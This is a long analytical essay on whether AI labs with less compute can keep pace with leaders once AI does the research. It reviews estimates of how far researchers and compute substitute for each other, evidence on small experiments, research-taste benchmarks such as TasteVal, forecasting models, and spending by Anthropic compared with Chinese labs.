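The estimates from manufacturing and from patents may not apply to AI labs. Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ from AI companies' own spending and hiring, using data from 2014 to 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to staff. They got two values from the same data, 2.58 and −0.10, depending on how they counted experiments in their model.

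### How the method works

A lab that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost spends its money so that the last dollar on chips adds as much research as the last dollar on salaries. If chips added more, the lab would hire fewer people and rent more chips. Under CES, a little more research compute adds research in proportion to αK^(−1/σ), and a few more staff add it in proportion to (1−α)H^(−1/σ). With w for the wage and r for the price of compute, the lab is at its cheapest mix when

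αK^(−1/σ) / r = (1−α)H^(−1/σ) / w

Solving for compute per employee and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + σ × ln(α/(1−α))

This is a straight line with slope σ, so Whitfill and Wu regress the log of compute per employee on the log of wages relative to compute prices, using one data point per lab per year.

The method's main advantage is that it requires no measure of research output. It also doesn't depend on the parallelization penalty or the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whitfill and Wu set aside labs' decisions about how much research to do and how much compute to spend on training and customers.

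The regression has a separate constant for each lab, so it compares each lab only with itself in other years. This removes lasting differences between labs in productivity and in how many chips they have, so the estimate comes from how labs changed as they grew, not from how followers differ from leaders. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research before 2025. They consider this borderline for 2024, but leaving that year out hardly changes the results.

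### The data

The paper covers DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Those ranges add up to 25 observations, but the regressions have 27. Most observations are from DeepMind and OpenAI, and about two are from DeepSeek, the only lab that looks like a follower.

| Variable | Source | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook, a business-data company, roughly once a year | Includes product and operations staff, so the research share has to stay constant |
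| Wages | DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018; for the rest, job postings, salary websites and news reports | Much guesswork outside the accounts; assumes salary is always 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute | Epoch AI's rental rates, converted to arithmetic operations per dollar | Guesswork about which chips each lab used; labs also own chips |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's database of notable models, added up for each lab and year | A year without a major model gets the previous year's figure |
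| Research compute | One third of training compute | Applies one press report about OpenAI in 2024 to every lab and year |

Whitfill and Wu call the last variable their coarsest. Later evidence suggests that the figure of one third is far too low. Denain and Wu (the same Cheryl Wu) estimate that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute in 2024 as on final training runs. A reader of the 2025 results had earlier pointed out that, by the paper's method, OpenAI's research compute would have cost about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on research in 2024.

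They replied that the size of the error doesn't matter. If true research compute is a multiple of the estimate, the multiple goes into the constant, and the slope stays the same as long as the multiple is unrelated to relative prices. That is correct, but the condition is hard to meet. Staff became steadily more expensive relative to chips, so anything else that rose or fell steadily over the decade is related to relative prices. If the true ratio of research to training compute rose tenfold while staff became a hundred times as expensive relative to chips, the raw-compute estimate of σ would be too low by 0.5. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate based on near-frontier experiments could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

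### The results

The table gives the main estimates and the checks. The first number in parentheses is a standard error that allows for correlated errors within each firm. Such standard errors tend to be too small when there are only four firms. The second number also accounts for Whitfill and Wu's uncertainty about the data. They reran the analysis many times, adding random noise to each variable in proportion to how unsure they were of it.

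| Data | Observations | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four labs | 27 | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |
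| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

With the larger standard errors, the 95% interval for the elasticity of substitution, σ, is about 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and about −0.9 to 0.7 for near-frontier experiments. Since σ can't be negative, the second interval effectively runs from 0 (perfect complements) to the manufacturing estimate of 0.7.

The last row addresses a possible confusion of cause and effect. If AI researchers became more productive, their wages and the compute each one could use might both rise, even if labs weren't responding to prices. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the change in relative wages predicted by local pay for skilled work. The results barely changed. Local pay predicts relative wages very well in the first version but only weakly in the second, so the check is weaker evidence there.

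Whitfill and Wu describe all the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. That is true for near-frontier experiments but not for raw compute. The raw-compute estimate from 2020 onward is less than one standard error above 1, and the one with adjusted prices is below 1, which would make labor and compute mild complements.

The adjusted estimate probably came from an objection in the online discussion of the results. Better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs, so a dollar buys more research than chip rental prices suggest. Whitfill and Wu agreed that they had understated how fast compute was getting cheaper, and reran the regression assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months. But better algorithms also increase each employee's effective compute by the same factor. Correcting both sides of the regression should move the slope from 2.58 toward 1,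 but not below it. The result of 0.89 therefore looks like a correction to prices alone, and a full correction would probably give a value between 1 and 2.58.

### Why counting near-frontier experiments reverses the answer

If a lab minimizes costs, the ratio of its compute spending to its staff spending is proportional to (w/r)^(σ−1). The share of its budget that goes to whichever input is getting relatively cheaper grows if σ is above 1 and shrinks if σ is below 1.

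The labs spent a growing share on compute. Chips became cheaper relative to staff, so if the input is raw compute, this implies σ above 1. In the other version, the input is experiments near the size of the lab's own training runs. Each one costs r × K_train / x, where K_train is training compute and x is the gain from extrapolating from smaller tests. If a test a thousandth the size of a full run is just as informative, x is 1,000. Training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Because the labs spent a growing share on an input whose relative price was rising, this version implies σ below 1.

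With that price, the regression becomes

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1−σ) × ln(K_train) + constant

The constant includes x, as long as labs didn't get better at extrapolating over the decade. If σ is 0, prices have no effect and compute per employee grows in proportion to the size of training runs, because every researcher needs a fixed number of full-size tests.

Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute, so training compute is on both sides of this equation. The regression can therefore fit research compute perfectly, which leaves only headcount to explain. The slope on prices is exactly the slope from a regression of log headcount on the same variables, with its sign reversed. An estimate of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute, labs had about 0.1% more staff when relative wages were 1% higher. It contains no separate information about how much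 compute the labs used for experiments, and the number of near-frontier experiments is constant by assumption.

When Whitfill and Wu first posted the results, they wrote that if they had to choose, they would choose the near-frontier version, because controlling for training compute shouldn't change the slope on prices if the raw version were right. They granted that this logic is far from airtight, since a control can make things worse when both models are wrong. The logic is even weaker with these data because any error in the training figures enters both sides of the regression, which raises the coefficient on training compute and lowers the slope on prices. The slope could therefore have fallen a long way even if the raw version were right.

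Some independent evidence supports the rise in compute's share of spending. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 imply that its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its headcount about 2.3-fold, so compute's share rose unless average pay grew by more than half every year. But these figures include compute used to serve customers, so they are weak evidence about research alone.

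### What each version means for a follower

If σ is 2.58 and K is raw compute, a follower is short mainly of AI researchers once AI does the research, as in the swap test. (This is also the version that leaves room for an intelligence explosion from software alone.)

If σ is about 0 and K counts near-frontier experiments, the follower is short only of experiments, and the size of that shortage depends on the size of the models it is trying to improve. To give a rough idea of how much model size matters, the table uses spending data from Denain and Wu. It divides each company's R&D compute spending outside final runs by the cost of its own final runs and, separately, by the cost of OpenAI's final runs.

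| | R&D compute spending outside final runs | In multiples of its own final runs | In multiples of OpenAI's final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.5 billion | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $189 million | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $109 million | 3.4 | 0.2 |

Z.ai could run three-quarters as many full-size experiments at its own scale as OpenAI could at OpenAI's, with about a twenty-fourth of the money. But Z.ai's whole budget wouldn't pay for half of one year's final runs at OpenAI's scale. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the first column also includes synthetic data and unreleased models. MiniMax's low figure in the third column may also be partly a choice, because a lab that can learn from the leader needs fewer experiments of its own.

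Whitfill and Wu point out that a lab doesn't have to train larger models every year. If it keeps aiming for the same capability, better algorithms shrink the training run it needs, so the same chips can run more experiments at that size. With software improving tenfold a year, a follower could in principle run ten times as many tests at last year's level of capability as it could a year earlier, though the leader may already have moved past models at that level.

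### Do labs pay what researchers and chips are worth?

The method assumes that labs buy each input until its price matches what one more unit adds. One commenter doubted this for Anthropic, guessing that doubling the company's researchers would make its research 1.5 times as fast, while doubling its chips would make it only 1.18 times as fast. Under Cobb-Douglas, those guesses imply that the company should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The commenter estimated the actual ratio at 0.28, about a ninth of that, and thought a failed assumption was more likely than a σ as extreme as −0.10 or 2.58.

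Whitfill and Wu answered with the best figures they knew of, $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute at OpenAI in 2024. That ratio of salaries to compute, 0.7, cuts the gap to about 3.5 if the guesses about doubling are right. The AI researchers polled for AI 2027 also expected little from more chips. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, argue that spending shares are informative even when a lab chooses badly, because they reflect what the lab believes each input is worth.

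A constant gap between price and value would do no harm, since it goes into each lab's constant. What would bias the slope is a gap that changed over the decade, and the commenter and Whitfill and Wu between them named several ways in which it could have:

- Labs pay staff largely in equity, which the commenter reckoned was worth hundreds of times as much as in 2017. Total pay may therefore have risen much faster than salaries.
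- Large buyers of chips get discounts that rental rates don't include, and some compute came through partnerships such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic.
- Fast-growing labs may find it harder to train and manage new staff than to pay them, so the real cost of a hire is higher than the wage.
- Since ChatGPT, labs have bought compute because it brings in revenue, or perhaps to stockpile it for the time when AI does the research.

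Whitfill and Wu accepted the general point that their cost-minimization problem may be misspecified, giving discounts and the cost of growing quickly as examples. They suggested adding the previous year's staff as a control.

Most of these problems would make the estimate of 2.58 too high. The first three mean that the price of staff relative to chips rose more than the data show, so the labs were responding to a larger price change than the regression assumes. For example, if the relative price rose 300-fold but the data show 100-fold, the estimate should be about 2.1. The fourth means that compute grew partly for reasons unrelated to the price of research. However, labs have probably hired more sales and product staff since ChatGPT, so total headcount may overstate the growth in researchers, which would make 2.58 too low.

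Whitfill and Wu also agreed that σ may not be constant. The lower estimate for 2020 onward would fit a σ that falls as the industry grows, but with 16 observations it could easily be chance. The model also doesn't distinguish between more researchers and better or faster ones. Another commenter noted that faster thinking might replace compute even if a larger staff can't, and that companies can't buy much faster thinking when all their researchers are people. Past hiring data therefore can't show whether faster AI researchers could replace compute.

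### Proposals for experiments

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no newer estimate of σ from AI companies' data. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues called the 2025 findings inconclusive. They said it was still unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows with the size of training runs, which is the point on which the two versions differ. Since the 2025 findings, Whitfill has co-written *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a forecast that assumes an answer and leaves labor out.

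Cunningham and colleagues think the best evidence would come from a lab that gave its teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute and compared their progress. They acknowledge this would be expensive and suggest varying AI labor instead of human labor to make it cheaper. Ho and Whitfill had earlier proposed giving researchers random compute budgets and testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They expected few organizations to be able to run the second experiment, because it takes enough compute for a frontier training run, and they doubted that experiments would settle everything.

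A short trial would also probably underestimate σ, because teams would have no time to reorganize around the extra labor. Short-run estimates from other industries have the same weakness.

The cheapest proposal is a survey. Cunningham and colleagues would ask managers at AI labs how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. Answers to the third question would measure the parallelization penalty, and answers to the first two would depend on α and σ. But doubling is too small a change to estimate σ well. With α = 0.5, twice the researchers would multiply progress by 1.47 even at σ = 2.58, against 1.41 under Cobb-Douglas, and no manager can guess that precisely. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the possible values much better. The doubling questions could still test for perfect complements, because twice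 the researchers would then add nothing.

The pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) gave each participant eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The study measures how much better AI labor helps with one task, which has no bearing on σ by itself. If METR also varied how many chips each participant could use, the study would be close to the experiment that Cunningham and colleagues want.

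Better data on how labs use their chips may arrive sooner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for R&D and for inference. These estimates are much closer to what Whitfill and Wu needed than a third of training compute is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly publish how they allocate compute, and includes a first snapshot of the company's own figures.

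Such figures would be especially useful if they separated compute for experiments from compute for AI researchers, a split on which Cunningham and colleagues found no data. When both inputs run on chips, wages and rental prices don't affect the split. The best ratio of chips for AI researchers to chips for experiments is proportional to a^(σ−1), where *a* is the amount of labor a unit of compute provides. If AI researchers came to need a tenth of the compute for the same work and a lab's ratio halved, σ would be about 0.7. At σ = 2.58, the ratio would rise almost fortyfold. The test would work properly only once AI did nearly all the research, because until then labs will be shifting chips to AI researchers simply because the models can do more of the work.

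## Can better researchers make up for fewer or smaller experiments?

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because one version of their model assumes that small tests reveal little about large models. If small tests reveal enough, a developer with less compute can still run plenty of them, and good researchers can make up for much of the compute it lacks.

Researchers can save compute by testing an idea on a small model and extrapolating the result to a large one. They can also choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before they ruin a run, and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. They can find more efficient algorithms, so that later experiments need less compute.

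### How much each saving might be worth

In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how many times faster each saving would make research at a leading lab. The middle column gives their guesses for when AI codes as well as the best people but people still choose the experiments. The last column gives the further gain once AI chooses the experiments too.

| Saving | AI does the coding | AI also chooses the experiments |
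|---|---|---|
| Putting all the chips behind the most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Catching bugs and stopping runs early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Experiments that test more things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Better research taste from more researchers | | 2 to 8 |
| Better research taste from abler researchers | | 1.5 to 5 |
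| Loss because the AI researchers share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |

At the middle of these ranges, the two taste rows together give a factor of 11, nearly as much as all the other gains in the last column combined. The forecasters multiplied every row together to get the 417-fold speedup that they rejected as too high. One likely reason is that the savings overlap, since a lab that chooses its experiments well has fewer bad runs to stop early.

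Two labs with equally good AI would mostly speed up by the same factor, so the follower's relative speed would mostly stay the same. The first row is an exception. A leader with human coders splits its chips among several teams, because one team can't keep them all busy while it is writing code. If the leader's top project gets 20% of its chips, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can give a project half as much compute by putting all its chips on it. Once AI writes code almost instantly, the leader can put all its chips on its top project for a while, and the follower then has only a tenth as much.

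### Do the biggest advances need big experiments?

For *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson (2025) and his team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed how language models in families such as GPT, LLaMA and DeepSeek had changed since about 2017. They sorted the advances into two kinds. Compute-independent advances help at small scale and keep helping as models grow. Compute-dependent advances do little for small models, or even harm them, and help only with a lot of compute.

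The team then tested some of the advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the original's size. They measured the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more compute the model would have needed to predict text equally well without the improvement. Three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of about 3.5 times: layer normalization (which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range), RoPE (which represents word order) and FlashAttention (which speeds up part of the calculation). Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, gave no gain in training. Josephson compared these results with published gains of 10 to 50 times for the transformer at large scale. He concluded that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain, and that export controls on chips would slow progress by making such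 advances harder to find.

The 99% seems much too high, because these gains multiply and so should be compared on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a 3.5-fold gain makes up 24% of the total when combined with a 50-fold gain and 35% when combined with a 10-fold gain.

Ryan Greenblatt made a more serious objection in a comment on the forum version of Josephson's post. He argued that the question is whether a lab can find an advance with small experiments, even if the advance helps large models more. He wrote that researchers had first found the three largest advances in the post, the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention, in runs of around 10^19 operations. That is about an hour on one H100 and about seven orders of magnitude less than the largest training runs of 2025. The first discoveries probably took 5 to 100 times fewer than 10^19 operations.

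He also pointed out that multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent advance the team had tested. It is meant to make a finished model cheaper to run, which the team didn't measure. Simple arithmetic on memory use predicts how much it helps at large scale. The experiments therefore confirm that a few advances are compute-independent but give no evidence about compute-dependent ones.

Greenblatt is right about the experiments, but his examples are less useful for judging future advances, as he partly acknowledges. He didn't pick them, and large single advances are probably easier to spot, so researchers tend to find them early, when all models are small. He thinks it quite plausible that the methods labs now keep secret are harder to predict from small tests.

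In the small experiments Anson Ho cited, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew fourfold when training compute grew thirtyfold. A lab could have seen from these tests that the transformer was better and that its advantage grew with size, but not how large the advantage would become. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives an advantage of over 10,000 times, far above Josephson's range. Because the advantage grows with compute, a follower with smaller models also gets less out of the same idea.

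Extrapolating from small runs sometimes works very well. A commenter noted that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller. Another pointed to GPT-4.5, which disappointed even though OpenAI presumably ran plenty of small tests for it too. According to a rumor in the same discussion, GPT-4.5 predicted text as well as expected but did worse than expected at actual tasks. If the rumor is true, OpenAI correctly extrapolated how well the model would predict text, but that didn't show how well it would do those tasks.

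### Why more ideas can require more large runs

Small tests also pass ideas that later fail at full scale. Suppose a lab tests 1,000 ideas on small models, and 10 of them would help a large one. If the tests pass 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, about 58 ideas pass and only 8 of those are good. The lab needs larger runs to find those 8, about seven runs for each good idea. If ten times as many AI researchers produced ten times as many ideas, the lab would also need ten times as many larger runs.

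Better researchers improve these numbers because more of their ideas are good. If 30 of the 1,000 ideas were good, about 73 would pass, including 24 good ones, and the lab would need only three larger runs for each success. A follower that can't do many large runs therefore gains more from improving its ideas than from having more of them.

This problem is probably less severe outside pretraining. Josephson's team left out post-training, which includes fine-tuning and learning from human ratings, and he notes that it often involves many experiments on smaller models. A developer with less compute can still run fewer of these experiments than the leader, but it can run them at a useful size.

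### Have near-frontier experiments become scarcer?

In the Forethought essay on compute bottlenecks, Davidson argues that large experiments can't be essential, because software progress didn't slow down as the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. He gives no figures, but a rough check is possible. Training AlexNet in 2012 took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations, and the largest runs of 2025 took about 10^26 by Greenblatt's comparison, an increase of about 200 million times. Greenblatt estimated that compute for AI experiments grew about 100 million times over the same period. By these numbers, the supply of near-frontier experiments has roughly halved. Both figures could be off by several times, so the real change could be anything from a tenfold fall to no fall.

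How much a fall in the number of experiments would slow research depends on σ and on how much labor grew in the meantime. The table shows how far that number would have to fall to cancel out the growth in labor, if α was 0.5 at the start.

| σ | Fall that cancels 10 times the labor | Fall that cancels 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any fall | any fall |
| 0.5 | 1.9-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0.71 | 3.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
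| 0.83 | 4.8-fold | 11-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

If the number of experiments halved, steady progress is evidence against perfect complements, and so against Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate that σ is about zero. It is little evidence against σ = 0.71.

The argument becomes stronger if ideas get harder to find. Suppose software efficiency tripled every year for a decade. With β = 0.53, the lowest of the estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, labs would have needed about 340 times as much research effort at the end of the decade as at the start to keep up that pace. Half as many experiments and 100 times the labor give only seven times the effort, even at σ = 1. So either smaller experiments contributed a great deal, or ideas didn't become nearly that much harder to find. But researchers estimate β by comparing progress with some measure of effort. If near-frontier experiments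 were the right measure, effort would have barely grown, and the same data would give a much lower β.

A commenter on Josephson's post suggested that if most advances help more at larger scale, labs may have kept up their pace only because their models kept growing. Progress with a fixed amount of compute would then slow down sharply. The same effect would hold back a follower whose models stay small.

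Josephson replies to Davidson that experiments now called small are much larger than they used to be. An experiment on hundreds of H100s is small next to GPT-4's training run but enormous by the standards of a few years ago, and it may be large enough to reveal most compute-dependent advances. This seems the most plausible reading of the history, and it leaves some followers in a difficult position. If a useful test costs a thousandth as much as OpenAI's final runs, Z.ai's R&D spending would pay for about 400 a year and OpenAI's for 9,400. If it costs a tenth as much, they could pay for 4 and 94. The ratio is the same either way, but a lab can do serious research with 400 experiments a year and very little with four.

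### The survey on the best researchers

Between November 2024 and March 2025, AI 2027's forecasters ran the survey that Davidson cited, asking eight researcher friends with experience at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best than if every researcher were at the median, with a factor of 3.25 coming from experiment selection. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 times as fast before they saw the answers.

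A real company already employs some of its best people, so the forecasters assumed that raising all its staff to that level would give half the gain on a logarithmic scale, or a 2.5-times speedup. Raising only their skill at choosing experiments would give a 1.8-times speedup. The forecasters estimated that a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would move at 0.4 of the leader's speed. If everyone at that lab chose experiments as well as the leader's best people, it would move at 0.4 × 1.8, or about 0.7, of the leader's speed.

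That would be a large recovery from hiring alone, but it depends on guesses by eight friends of the forecasters about a company none of them has seen. Kokotajlo and Lifland also believe that AI could become at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at choosing experiments, because they see no sharp diminishing returns among the best people and no sign that humans are near the limits of intelligence. These are reasons to expect some room above the human range, but they don't support any particular figure.

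### TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, a benchmark published in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn measure part of research taste directly. They gave AI models and human experts the same research problems and the same limited compute, and compared how much compute each needed to get equally good results.

The benchmark has eight tasks, including choosing pretraining data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published an unused one. The task is to select 500 million tokens (pieces of words) from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts clean text in all nine languages.

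The study splits the work between two roles to keep coding skill from affecting the result. The Researcher, the model or person being tested, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs the experiments on a single H100, without knowing whether the Researcher is human. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip use or 120 hours in total. The Researcher sees scores on one set of data, but the final score comes from another set that the Researcher never sees.

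Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with experience at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, and paid them to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before the tasks. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments, and models were compared against the best attempt. For example, if the expert reached their final score after 40 hours and a model reached the same score after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

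Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023. All the models had the same chip and Coder, so on these tasks better judgment alone was worth a roughly 75-fold difference in compute. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, since it sets their average attempt against the best human one. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123.

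Several findings make the result less impressive for research at the frontier:

- The tasks give quick, clear feedback. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance.
- None of the 540 final submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the human ones. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence about whether AI could find the next transformer.
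- The quality of the final results improved much more slowly than the speed of reaching them. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months, but final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months throughout.
- Models were worse than the strongest experts at judging whether a result was real. Those experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, and rarely stopped one early except for bugs.

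TasteVal also leaves out choosing which problem to work on, which may be the most valuable part of taste. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer to testing this, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers compared. According to *TASTE*, human researchers agree with the benchmark's choices 77% of the time, and models do worse. In an online discussion, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed and revised their judgments, which the models couldn't do, and that people agreed better than chance only after these discussions. A reply confirmed both points, so the gap between researchers and models may partly reflect the method.

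### Does taste use up compute?

In principle, choosing better experiments requires no extra chips. But AI models that do research run on chips themselves, and they use more computing time when they think longer. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 at several levels of effort and found that its multiplier rose with the amount of text it generated. In the most demanding version, the model had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it often wrote down predictions in advance and listed the conditions under which it would stop a run. This made it 1.38 times as efficient as its normal maximum setting and cost 53% more, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

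*The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests models' choices at forks in long tasks, found instead that a larger reasoning budget did not improve accuracy, perhaps because the evidence that settles a choice often appears only in later work. Both findings could hold if thinking helps most when a researcher already has results to think about, as in TasteVal.

Thinking was a large part of the cost in TasteVal. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed, 40 hours of chip time costs $100, so most of the $282 cost of an Opus 5.5 run came from using the AI models. A single experiment in a frontier lab may use hundreds of chips for days, and the same amount of thinking would add almost nothing to its cost. A follower that runs mostly small experiments would use a larger share of its chips for thinking.

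### How the AI Futures Model combines taste with compute

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 gives taste a much bigger role than the two-input formula does. It calculates research effort in two steps. A CES function first combines coding labor and experiment compute into experiment throughput, which is roughly how much experimental work the lab gets done:

X = [α(K^0.65)^ρ + (1−α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

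K is experiment compute and L is coding labor. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 are parallelization penalties, so ten times the compute counts as 4.5 times as much, and ten times the coders count as 3.2 times as many. L comes from another CES function that combines many coding tasks. Its ρ is −2, so a lab can't easily make up for one unfinished task by doing more of another.

The model then multiplies throughput by research taste, T:

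research effort = T × X

Research effort then raises software efficiency in the way METR's equation describes. Doubling research taste doubles research effort. The project estimates that ten times the compute gives 2.5 times the effort, so doubling compute raises effort by only about a third. Scarce compute also doesn't limit how much better taste can increase research effort.

A median researcher has a taste of T = 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations higher, has T = 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The model assumes that this multiplier also applies beyond the human range, and that AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute grows tenfold. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would then choose experiments about 50 times as well as a median researcher, but nobody can check this yet.

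*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) updates the parameters, taking early TasteVal results into account. Lifland raised his median for how fast AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and his median for the value of top human taste from 3.7 to 4. Halstead chose 2.69 and 4.35, while Kokotajlo kept his values at 3 and about 4.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's recent trend into the model and kept Kokotajlo's other parameters, the estimated chance of a "taste-only singularity" rose from 51% to 88%. In such a singularity, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Jaffe and Sherburn call the calculation a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast at a frontier lab as it does on one H100.

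The model has also underestimated current progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's report on Anthropic to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of that happening by November 2026 was less than 4%. They couldn't settle on an explanation for the mismatch, so the parameter values above deserve little confidence.

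### What taste does for a follower

With these parameters, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute does better than in the simple CES example because of the penalties. Once AI does all the research, the follower's throughput is between 0.22 and 0.32 of the leader's for any α. At α = 0.5, with 1,000 units of coding labor per unit of compute, the ratio is 0.25. If both labs have equally good models, taste multiplies their effort by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 0.25.

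A follower with a weaker model can run fewer experiments and also chooses them less well. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the best Chinese models about four months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index and suggests the true gap may be larger. The faster models improve at choosing experiments, the greater the disadvantage from a four-month lag.

| Follower's model | Taste relative to leader | Relative speed |
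|---|---|---|
| As good as the leader's | 1 | 0.25 |
| Four months behind, taste doubling every 14 months | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Four months behind, taste doubling every 6.4 months | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Four months behind, taste doubling every 3 months | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The 14-month and 3-month figures are TasteVal's trends before and after December 2025, and the 6.4-month figure follows from Kokotajlo's August parameters. At the newest rate, a follower four months behind loses more than half its speed. A follower that can copy or rent the leader's model avoids most of this loss.

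A follower could in principle make up for having fewer chips with better research taste. At 0.25 times the leader's speed, it would need taste about four times as good as the leader's to catch up to that speed, which is roughly the gap in the model between a median researcher and one of the very best. This result assumes that taste multiplies all research effort. Jaffe and Sherburn instead describe taste as a multiplier on experiment compute. If taste multiplied K inside the CES function, the follower would need taste about 33 times as good, because the penalty on compute and a shortage of coders would limit the gains from extra effective experiments.

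TasteVal's measurements favor the more generous version, at least for small experiments. Each attempt had one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that this differs from reaching it with half the hardware, because more time allows more rounds of learning from results, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round. If an experiment is small enough for both labs to run, the follower can go through as many rounds in a year as the leader, and its researchers' judgment counts in every round. If an experiment needs most of the follower's chips, the follower has to finish it before starting the next, and the leader gets ahead in rounds as well.

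## How have labs with less compute kept up so far?

The best evidence on labs with less compute comes from China, where export controls and smaller budgets leave AI companies with far fewer chips than OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese companies have still usually matched the best American models within a year.

### The size of the gap

The table compares annual spending at Anthropic with that of two smaller Chinese companies, using figures from Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*. The third row is total spending minus compute.

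| | Anthropic | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion | $0.14 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Compute for customers | $2.7 billion | $0.04 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Everything else | $2.9 billion | $0.14 billion | $0.12 billion |
| R&D share of all compute | 60% | 78% | 95% |

Anthropic spent 29 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai (or 19 times, using Denain and Wu's higher figure for Z.ai). Its budget has since grown much larger. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Low Down reported that DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, in May 2026, brought in 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion. That would pay for about two months of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate.

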